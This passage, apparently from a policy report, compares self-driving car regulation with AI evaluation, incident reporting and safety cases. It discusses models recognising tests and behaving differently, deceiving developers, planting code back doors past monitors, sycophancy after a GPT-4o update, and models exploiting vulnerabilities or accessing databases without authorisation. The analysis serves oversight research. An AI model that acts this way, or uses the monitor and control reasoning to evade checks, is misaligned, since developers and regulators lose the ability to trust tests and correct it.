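If the measured rate is a hundred times below the limit, a fourfold error is tolerable, but a 99-fold error usually isn't. Models can also flag a particular test as an evaluation more often than their overall score suggests. In Li and colleagues' study, the three strongest models answered "evaluation" more than 83% of the time on average on a subset of the benchmarks.

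This model is deliberately pessimistic, and most failures do not work like it. An AI system that gets a drug interaction wrong because it never learned the right answer will also get it wrong in a test. Current test results therefore look reasonably sound for ordinary mistakes. They are much weaker support for the claim that a system would not deceive its developer, because the tester's worry there is that it behaves differently in tests and in use.

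### Tuning, contamination and recognition

It is easy to confuse a model's ability to recognise a test with two more familiar problems, and the remedies used for automated vehicles do not work equally well on all three.

**Tuning to a published test.** Suppose a rule required cut-in tests only at a closing speed of 30 km/h and a gap of 20 metres. Engineers could adjust the brakes until the car passed, without making it any safer at 40 km/h. Unannounced tests and varied parameters work well against this, so SAE's proposal to let the assessor change the starting conditions is important. If the engineers respond by tuning the car for the whole range of speeds and gaps, they make a better car. An AI developer could likewise train a model to refuse the particular requests in a public benchmark, and an assessor could expose this by writing new ones.

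Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only then. The deception came to light in 2015, after researchers measured exhaust from cars on the road. So cars can also be programmed to detect tests, but in that case people had written the instructions, and investigators could look for the code and for whoever ordered it.

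A model may have been accidentally trained on a test's questions, and even its answers, which usually raises its score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this error is on the cautious side because the model looks more capable than it is. But in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, the model looks safer than it is.

Secret, newly written questions are the best remedy for a model's earlier exposure to test questions, and they also help measure its effect. If a model gets 90% on published questions and 70% on new ones of equal difficulty, exposure probably accounts for about 20 points. Changing the details of a published question helps only if it changes the right answer, so a dosage problem needs new numbers that make the model work it out again, not just a new patient name. Trials with real users also help, since most of what people ask is not in any benchmark.

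The usual remedies mostly fail when a model can infer that it is being tested. An unannounced test surprises the company, but the model responds to the content of the conversation, which is the same as in an announced test. Varying the parameters of an artificial situation only produces more artificial situations. The equivalent of a road trial, in which the model does real work for real people, helps because there is no test to recognise, but any harm is also real. A carmaker can put a safety driver behind the wheel during road trials, whereas an AI developer has to rely on a small release, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model.

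These problems can also make each other worse. If Deckenbach and colleagues are right, a model trained on a lot of text about evaluations may behave differently during them. Keeping test material out of the training data would then protect against this as well as against inflated scores.

### Tests built from real usage

The closest thing to a road trial before release is a test built from past conversations. OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations to forecast failure rates and to try to avoid evaluation awareness, since real users wrote all the user messages in such a test.

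The accuracy of those forecasts is encouraging here as well, because if models had routinely recognised the replays and behaved better in them, the forecasts should all have been much too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replays and the live product, which are the same kind of reality gap as Riedmaier's. Developers can treat this gap the same way, by measuring the error after each release and widening the next forecast to match. After the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, a cautious developer that forecast 2 cases per 100,000 for a similar behaviour would plan for as many as 42.

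Li and colleagues looked at how natural such rebuilt conversations are. They took real conversations with models from several companies, removed the last few messages and had another model regenerate them. The identity of the original model explained about the same share of the variation in the ratings however many messages they replaced (between 8.4% and 11.3%), even when they replaced nine. This suggests that the original model's style was not mainly in its latest reply.

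This means that a rebuilt conversation carries traces of whichever model took part in the original, though it doesn't mean that models identify replays as tests. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested. A large developer can easily do that with its own traffic, but an outside evaluator usually has to rely on public collections. The most realistic test is therefore usually available to the developer, which also has the most reason to want a good result.

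Agents are harder to test by replay. If the old model read a file and the new one decides to delete it, the recording doesn't show what would happen next, so the tester has to invent it. Driving engineers face the same problem with recorded traffic. A recording of a cut-in cannot show what the other driver would have done if the car behind had braked sooner. Engineers therefore simulate the other driver and check the simulation against how people drive on real roads. An AI tester has to simulate every website, database and colleague that the agent might deal with once it departs from the recording, and an error in any of these simulations can make the test less like real use.

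## Monitoring, reporting and changes after release

Every test programme leaves some situations out, so the sixth premise of the approval argument is that monitoring after release catches what the tests miss and that someone corrects it. This has gone wrong at two robotaxi companies. In 2023 Cruise had a full recording of a crash but did not tell regulators about the worst part of the crash. In autumn 2026 Waymo knew that its cars were driving into closed freeway lanes, and sent out a software update that did not fix the problem.

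### From a crash to a new approval

The UN rules set out what should happen if, for example, an automated car on a motorway brakes too late in heavy rain and hits a car that has cut in front of it.

The car's data recorder preserves the evidence, but under United Nations Regulation 157 its purpose is only to determine the interactions between the system and the driver, which mostly means finding out who was driving. The global text for driverless vehicles has broader requirements. In April 2026 the working group on recorders agreed that the device must store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 100 km/h, that covers the last 194 metres before the impact, which is enough to show most cut-ins but not that a camera lens had been getting dirtier for the past hour. Sidley notes that the manufacturer must also supply the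 data in a standard format and explain how to interpret them.

The manufacturer then reports the crash to the authority. The global text requires reports of "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving. The EU's rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, specifies which data from real use manufacturers must report. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies the link between these reports and the analysis, system updates and continuous improvement that should follow.

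Next, engineers look for the cause. They might replay the recording in a simulator and find that the software misjudges the sideways speed of a car throwing up spray. But they may not find a cause. Some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned the drafters in October 2026 that faults in such systems can be hard to reproduce and trace to a root cause.

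When a manufacturer updates an approved vehicle's software, the authority has to decide whether its approval still applies. Under Regulation 157, the authority approves a vehicle type, a category of vehicles that do not differ in essential aspects such as the design of the lane-keeping system. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change to the type. The authority can then revise the paperwork if the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new approval. The approved software has an identification number that has to change only if the update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same number may run slightly different software.

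The rain update changes how the car brakes, so it would probably need an extension of its approval. The authority should also repeat some dry-weather tests, because a car that is more sensitive to spray may also brake when it doesn't need to.

Re-approving every update takes time, and companies that train their driving software on data from their fleets may want to update it often. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers adopt an "AI management system", a set of company procedures for handling data, testing models and controlling changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, one aim is to avoid re-approving model updates. This would allow faster corrections, but the authority would rely more on the manufacturer to judge which changes matter.

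### The US crash-reporting order

The United States does not approve vehicles in advance, so it depends more on reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the current reporting rules in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect in June 2025. In May 2026, the agency decided to keep the order unchanged for now.

A named company must report a crash if its automated driving system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. It must report within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a tow truck removed a vehicle. Most other crashes with property damage go into a monthly report. The company must report a crash even if its car hit nothing, for example if someone alleges that the car braked oddly and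 caused two other vehicles to collide.

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

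NHTSA expects about 5,400 first reports a year about automated driving systems and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare. This is a light burden for companies that already record everything their cars do.

The order leaves out two things that a safety researcher would want. One is mileage. Suppose company A reports 50 crashes and company B reports 10. If A's cars drove 100 million miles and B's drove 5 million, A had 0.5 crashes per million miles and B had 2, so B's crash rate is four times A's even though it reported fewer crashes. NHTSA replies that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation.

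The order also leaves out near misses, because NHTSA thinks they would add too much to the reporting burden. The UN drafters are more interested in them. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. That is good, but crashes are so rare that most warnings would still be false. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, an indicator that flags 80% of those trips and 20% of the others would flag about 2,500 harmless trips for every crash it caught. A regulator could still use the indicator to see whether a fleet was driving closer to other cars than it did the month before.

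### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that the company had not shown it footage of the dragging, while Cruise said that it had played the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the video, but a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and nobody had then described the dragging in words. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

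The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

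Cruise's engineering response worked reasonably well. The company had the recording, found the fault and issued a correction in about five weeks. But a regulator that believed the first reports would have concluded that a human driver caused the crash and that the automated vehicle could hardly have avoided it. The regulator would have had no reason to ask for a correction.

Even under the current order, a company would describe an event like this mainly in the free-text narrative. According to NHTSA, a company may claim only three items as confidential business information: the narrative, the version name of the driving system, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD). NHTSA sees all three, but independent researchers may not see the ones they most need. The safest remedy for a misleading summary is for the regulator to obtain the raw recording without having to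 ask for the right part.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo had trouble correcting a fault after release. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A similar fault had appeared by the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the federal recall notice, counts at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but within days three more cars had driven into lanes marked as closed by cones.

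On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for the closed lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the two still had no fix at the end of the month.

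Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane cases. If so, none of them met the federal order's definition of a crash, and the company did not have to report them under that order. The recalls came under a separate duty to report safety defects. A regulator that relied only on crash reports could have missed the pattern until a vehicle hit a road worker.

Waymo's experience also shows how long it takes to confirm that a correction works. Eight cases in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If the update had made no difference, the cars would still have had a 5% chance of going two weeks without another case. Waymo therefore needed about two weeks without a case to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show a tenfold fall, assuming that the cars kept driving the same distance on freeways. Because they have stopped driving there,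 Waymo has to rely on simulation, closed tracks or trips with a safety driver, the kinds of evidence that failed to reveal the problem the first time.

Still, this looks more like a partial success than a failure of monitoring. The cars made the same mistake repeatedly, and two authorities and the company responded before anyone was injured.

### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The law treats a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, requires no harm.

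The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets a lower threshold for reporting. A provider must report any serious incident in which its model was directly or indirectly involved, including a single death. The most urgent reports concern serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be short. The provider then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

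| | US crash-reporting order | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest trigger | Minor property damage in some crashes | Deception that materially raises catastrophic risk, or a death or injury of a listed kind | Serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment |
| First report due | 5 days, or the middle of the next month | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
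| What the public gets | Individual reports every month, with redactions | An anonymised yearly summary | No routine publication |

A case from 2025 shows how much the definitions matter. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model did most of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Under the EU Code, this would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. It probably wouldn't be reportable under SB 53, since nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

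The public record so far consists mostly of what companies choose to publish about accounts they have banned. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports, does not have to publish its first summary until 2027. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues says that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. It predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones. It also says that how to sort incoming reports is an open design question. Crashes are fairly easy to triage because an ambulance or a deployed airbag is a good first sign of severity, but an official who reads that a model "attempted to disable logging" may need a week of expert help to work out whether it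 was a bug.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The clearest AI counterpart to a vehicle recall happened in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

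By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The investigation found several causes that had each seemed harmless alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so the signal probably weakened the training that had limited flattery. The model had passed its standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. A few expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released it. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of this kind as a reason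 to block a release, even if the metrics look good.

OpenAI took four days from full release to full withdrawal. It was in an easier position than Waymo because it could go back to an earlier version without the fault. Waymo had no earlier version that handled closed lanes properly.

The sycophancy was also easy to see because it appeared in ordinary conversations, and users posted thousands of examples. Those users would not have complained if the update had instead made the model slightly more helpful to people planning a poisoning. Sycophancy is not an incident under SB 53, and under the EU Code it becomes one only if it contributes to serious harm. The problem that led to the recall therefore fell outside the main reporting rules, as Waymo's problem with closed lanes did.

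### Tracing harm to a model

Harm from a chatbot can be harder to trace than a car crash, which happens at a specific time and place and usually leaves the car at the scene. The harm may occur weeks after the conversation, in a home where nobody knows about the conversation. Police investigating a poisoning may never learn that the poisoner asked a model for advice, or which of several models gave the useful part.

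Even when investigators have a record of the conversation, they may disagree about what it caused. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. A court can examine one such case in depth, but a regulator that wants to know whether a model makes suicide more common must compare the model's users with similar people who did not use it. In driving, police records allow a rough comparison of this kind.

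Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company supplies the model and another builds the product. Carmakers may soon face this problem too. In October 2026 the United Kingdom gave the drafters its initial thoughts on approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell it to several manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the likely difficulties. If the hospital's triage tool misses a heart attack, finding the cause takes both the hospital's patient record and the developer's knowledge of what changed in the model last month.

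### Miles, conversations and private records

Distance is a useful denominator for crashes because, on similar roads, a car that drives twice as far has about twice as many chances to crash. The number of conversations is a less useful denominator for AI incidents, because a conversation may be one question about a recipe or a three-day programming job. If a developer's customers switch from a billion short chats to 100 million long agent tasks and the number of incidents stays at 100, the rate per conversation rises tenfold, though the rate per hour of work may not have changed. Developers could report incident rates using several denominators, such as users, messages and hours of agent activity, and list chat and agents separately.

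In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure is valuable because no outsider could have produced it, but it doesn't show whether the model improved or worsened these users' state of mind.

Collecting such figures means reading private conversations, or at least having software read them. A car's recorder can protect privacy quite well because an impact determines which 14 seconds it keeps. A chatbot has no equivalent of an impact sensor, so when the harm comes to light, the company either still has the whole conversation or has already deleted it. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. When a US court ordered it in 2025 to keep them as evidence in a copyright case, the company objected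 that this violated its users' privacy.

Developers can avoid part of this conflict. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. This works for spotting trends such as growing flattery, but it is badly suited to the rarest harms, because a single person planning an attack doesn't form a group. For those, companies use classifiers that flag particular conversations for review, which means some innocent users lose a little privacy. Keeping flagged conversations for years and deleting the rest quickly seems a reasonable compromise, though it also deletes every harmful conversation that the classifier missed.

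### Vehicle types and model versions

A model's name identifies much less than a vehicle type does. By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. The change of 27 April altered the model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people without touching the weights. An identification number for a deployed model would therefore have to cover the weights, the system prompt, the available tools, the safeguards and how much computing the model may use for each answer. Such a number would be easy to produce, but deciding which changes are big enough to require new tests is harder than it is for cars, because a one-line instruction can matter more than a month of further training.

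Under the EU Code, a provider must carry out a full risk assessment before release. It must update that assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, changes in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also report again at least every six months, with some exceptions. The list is sensible, and in one respect it goes further than vehicle type rules, because a change in the world can trigger a new assessment even if the product stays the same. But the provider decides whether a change is material, whereas a carmaker must notify the authority and let it decide.

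SB 53 requires a new public report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". A developer could reasonably argue that the GPT-4o update was too small to count.

Customers change models too. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if it uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that, but a customer can weaken a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of it. The Commission presumably chose computing because it is easy to measure, but the amount used is a poor guide to whether the old test results still apply.

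Developers often let business customers keep a fixed version of a model, as the hospital would want for its triage tool. But if the developer corrects a dangerous fault in the latest version, the hospital doesn't get the correction until it switches, and it can't safely switch without repeating its tests. The carmaker in the rain example has the same problem, but it controls both the software and the tests.

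### Taking a release back

Waymo owns its cars and can update or stop all of them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control, although users may resist. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Withdrawal is harder still when businesses have built products on a model, because a regulator that orders the model offline may also shut down services such as a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's triage.

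When a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer can only publish a better version and hope that people adopt it. Careful users will, and a hospital with its own copy could install the correction after testing it, but the people the developer most wants to reach have no reason to switch. The developer also cannot monitor copies after they are downloaded. Both parts of the sixth premise, monitoring and correction, therefore fail for published weights, except where a later user, such as the hospital, takes over those tasks for its own product.

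### Harms that allow no second chance

Learning from incidents works only if the early ones are survivable. Road safety has improved this way for a century, and a great many people died in the process, but no single crash threatened a whole country. If the first serious incident with a model is an engineered epidemic, a report within ten days will do little to limit the harm.

Staged release reduces the damage that an unknown fault can do. The developer begins with a few users, watches for a set period, and admits more only if nothing serious happens. The rule of three, which puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* after *n* clean uses, shows how fast the release can safely grow. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as

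*kn* × 3/*n* = 3*k*.

A stage twice as large could therefore bring up to about six failures, and one ten times as large up to about 30. Thirty cases of a fault like sycophancy would do little harm and the developer could learn from them, so tenfold growth is fine. If each failure might kill one person, a regulator should want much smaller steps. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, no growth rate is slow enough. Before the first stage begins, the developer needs evidence that the model can't provide the help needed to cause the catastrophe, or that its safeguards prevent it from doing so.

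The sum is also valid only if early users resemble later ones. Few trusted partners try to build weapons, and an attacker can wait for general access. To limit misuse, developers would therefore do better to expand what people can do with the model in stages than to only increase the number of users gradually. They could first release it without internet access or fine-tuning, or limit its strongest hacking abilities to people who defend computer networks, so that these defenders can fix weaknesses before others find them. Robotaxi companies similarly add driving conditions in stages. Waymo was using freeways in fewer than half of its operating areas when the closed-lane problem appeared.

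If an automated car would prevent most of the injuries human drivers cause, each month of delay leaves more people hurt. A company that waits may also lose customers to one that does not. These are good reasons to keep the release stages short and to write down in advance what would stop the next one, but weak reasons to skip the stages, because the first few thousand users usually reveal the common faults within days.

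In 2019, OpenAI released downloadable weights for its language model GPT-2 in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest. Before releasing the largest, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That report was limited evidence, since OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies. A developer that intends to publish weights today could first run the same model on its own servers for several months. It could then examine real usage records and still decide not to publish the weights.

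## Safety cases and who judges them

Someone has to argue from test results and monitoring records that a product is safe enough, and someone else has to judge the argument. UN Regulation 157 settles much of this in advance by specifying the critical situations and describing a careful driver. Regulation 185 leaves most of it to the manufacturer, which writes a safety case, and to the authority that judges it.

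### Why driving regulators moved away from fixed tests

Regulation 157 has a formula for cut-ins, but Sidley notes that the global text that parallels Regulation 185 has no objective, quantitative performance requirements. It says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and that the system must aim to make unavoidable crashes less severe.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and let operators choose how to meet them, because operators knew their plants best and detailed rules tended to fall behind in fast-changing industries. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing adopted safety cases after their own disasters.

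A safety case also suits a regulation that has to cover both motorway lorries and city shuttles, and it gives countries some room to adapt the approach to their own laws. But it fits American law badly because, as Sidley points out, federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Objective standards make sense under self-certification, because a manufacturer that certifies its own car needs to know what it is promising, and a regulator that wants to punish a false promise has to prove that it was false.

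Without fixed tests, cars are harder to compare. Suppose one manufacturer bases its safety case on a simulated attentive driver and another on crash statistics from a single city. Both cases may be sound, but they don't show which car is safer.

A refusal is also harder to defend under Regulation 185 than under Regulation 157. An authority that fails a car under Regulation 157 can point to a crash that, by the formula, the car should have avoided. Under Regulation 185, it may have to say that the manufacturer's argument did not convince it, and the manufacturer can reply that a more competent engineer would have been convinced. But the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, so a serious gap in the argument is reason enough to refuse, even without an observed crash.

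The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the new rules with reservations. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The FIA expects the true test to come from experience on the road, and warns that a vehicle may be able to drive itself while its owner does not know how to use the system safely. A safety case could address that problem if the authority asks about it, whereas a track test of braking would never reveal it.

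### Auditing the company

Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, which is the set of procedures they use to find and deal with hazards. According to Sidley, the global text calls for periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external.

In a typical audit, the auditor might check who has the power to stop a release, then pick 20 old hazard reports and trace what the engineers did about each one. None of this requires driving the car. At Cruise, an auditor could have asked who compared crash reports with the recordings before the company sent the reports to regulators. This kind of evidence is useful because it provides some information about next year's software, which nobody can test yet.

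But a company with excellent procedures can still build a car that misjudges spray, and procedures can turn into paperwork. Habli and colleagues give the example of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but acknowledge the criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible.

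### A safety case for cut-ins

A small part of a manufacturer's safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** on motorways at up to 130 km/h, the car poses no unreasonable risk from cut-ins.
- **Argument:** the tested cut-ins represent those that happen on these roads, the car avoids every crash that a careful driver would avoid, and the simulator does not make the car look better than it is.
- **Evidence:** traffic recordings, 160,000 simulated runs, and track runs that repeat some of the simulated ones.

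The assessor can see from the argument what each piece of evidence is for. If the recordings come from Germany and the manufacturer wants to sell the car in Japan, the first step of the argument is in doubt, even if the simulated runs are flawless. New recordings from Japan might resolve the doubt, but more simulated runs would not.

Habli and colleagues attach separate "confidence arguments" to the points on which a case most depends, such as whether the engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios. An assessor should probably examine that point most closely, because a hazard that nobody thought of will not appear in the rest of the case.

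### Four arguments for a frontier model

Clymer and colleagues proposed four types of safety argument for advanced AI, which differ in what they assume about the model. Habli and colleagues adapted them into a template. A company that lets its own model write much of its code might use such an argument to show that the model will not plant a back door that causes a disaster.

The company could argue from **inability**, claiming that the model can't write a back door that the company's reviewers would miss. To support this, testers would order the model to try, help it as much as they could, and show that the reviewers found every attempt.

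If some attempts succeed, the company needs to argue from **control**, meaning that its safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm. Testers again tell the model to attack, but now they measure how well the safeguards stop it. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts, a single act of sabotage has a 5% chance of getting past it. A plan that needs three separate acts has a 0.05³ chance, or one in 8,000, if the monitor's misses are independent. An argument from control is therefore much more convincing for slow, multi-step plans than for a single irreversible act.

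An argument from **trustworthiness** is that the model would not try to cause harm, even if it could succeed. The evidence comes from behavioural tests and what researchers know about the model's training. This evidence is weaker than it looks if the model can recognise a test.

**Deference** means relying on the judgement of another AI system, which Clymer and colleagues call a credible advisor. A company might do this once its models' work becomes too complicated for people to assess. McDermid, Jia and Habli criticise this type of argument in their paper on upstream and downstream safety. The obvious difficulty is that the advisor needs a safety case too. That case is harder to make than the original one if the advisor is more capable than the model it judges, and the two may share faults if the company trained them in the same way. *The BIG Argument*, which the same three researchers helped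 to write, includes a template that at least requires a company to define what makes an advisor credible.

People often defer to experts whose work they can't check, because those experts have been right before. An AI advisor could earn a track record in the same way, but the record would cover only questions whose answers people eventually learned, and whether a system contains a well-hidden back door may not be one of them.

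### Joining the model's case to the product's

None of these four arguments shows that a hospital's triage tool is safe. Habli and colleagues therefore divide the whole case into modules. The top module covers the balance of benefits, harms and fairness. The next covers the system in its setting, such as a hospital department, and the modules below that cover the AI models inside the system. A general-purpose model has its own module, which several products can share.

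The modules have to connect, and one example shows how. A research team trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians know that a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient, so the team measured how often the model recommended large changes. It did so in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made large changes in 3% of the same cases. The team then penalised large changes in training and gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and the model's figure fell to 8%.

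That is a big improvement, but 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The people writing the hospital's module have to decide whether 8% is acceptable, because that depends on matters outside the model, such as whether a nurse has to confirm each change.

The hospital's case for the triage tool would take some claims from the developer's module, such as the claim that the model does not behave differently under test. If the developer later withdrew that claim, the hospital would know which part of its own case was no longer supported. Habli and colleagues accept that behaviour such as hiding abilities from testers is a concern in any setting, so they want a separate module for the general model. They also say that safety arguments for frontier models are at an early stage, have not had independent scrutiny and badly need worked examples.

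### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports, together with METR's reviews of them, are the closest thing to a worked example. The second report, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and is 186 pages long. It covers several threats, starting with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the previous rating had been "very low". Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, among them:

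- models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities;
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low;
- severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, so that it affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely;
- Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts.

The first claim is an inability argument, the third is about trustworthiness, and the fourth is about control. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but does not rest the case on Claude's opinion, as a true argument from deference would.

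Anthropic supports the third claim with four others, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the current models' training, and tests of the current models' alignment. In two of the four, Anthropic claims only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion only if they are fairly independent. Confidence in the earlier models presumably rests partly on similar alignment tests, so a fault in those tests would weaken at least two of the four claims. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

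Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

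This is a bit like an assessor agreeing that a car is safe mostly because it can't go faster than walking pace. The conclusion may be correct today, but it gives little reassurance about a faster car with the same brakes.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which may be the more serious criticism. Suppose a developer's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 50% of the time when it is high. A rating of "low" then favours low risk by less than two to one, regardless of the length of the report supporting it.

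METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the claim in Anthropic's first report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. From the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

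By the second report, this threat had become harder to dismiss. According to the commentary, Anthropic kept its rating of "low" with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports, perhaps for good reasons, whereas a carmaker cannot revise Regulation 157 between applications.

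Even a careful reviewer can miss a false premise that the developer does not know about. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block chemical and biological misuse. The commentary describes the result as a quiet retroactive downgrade.

### What reviewers can see and publish

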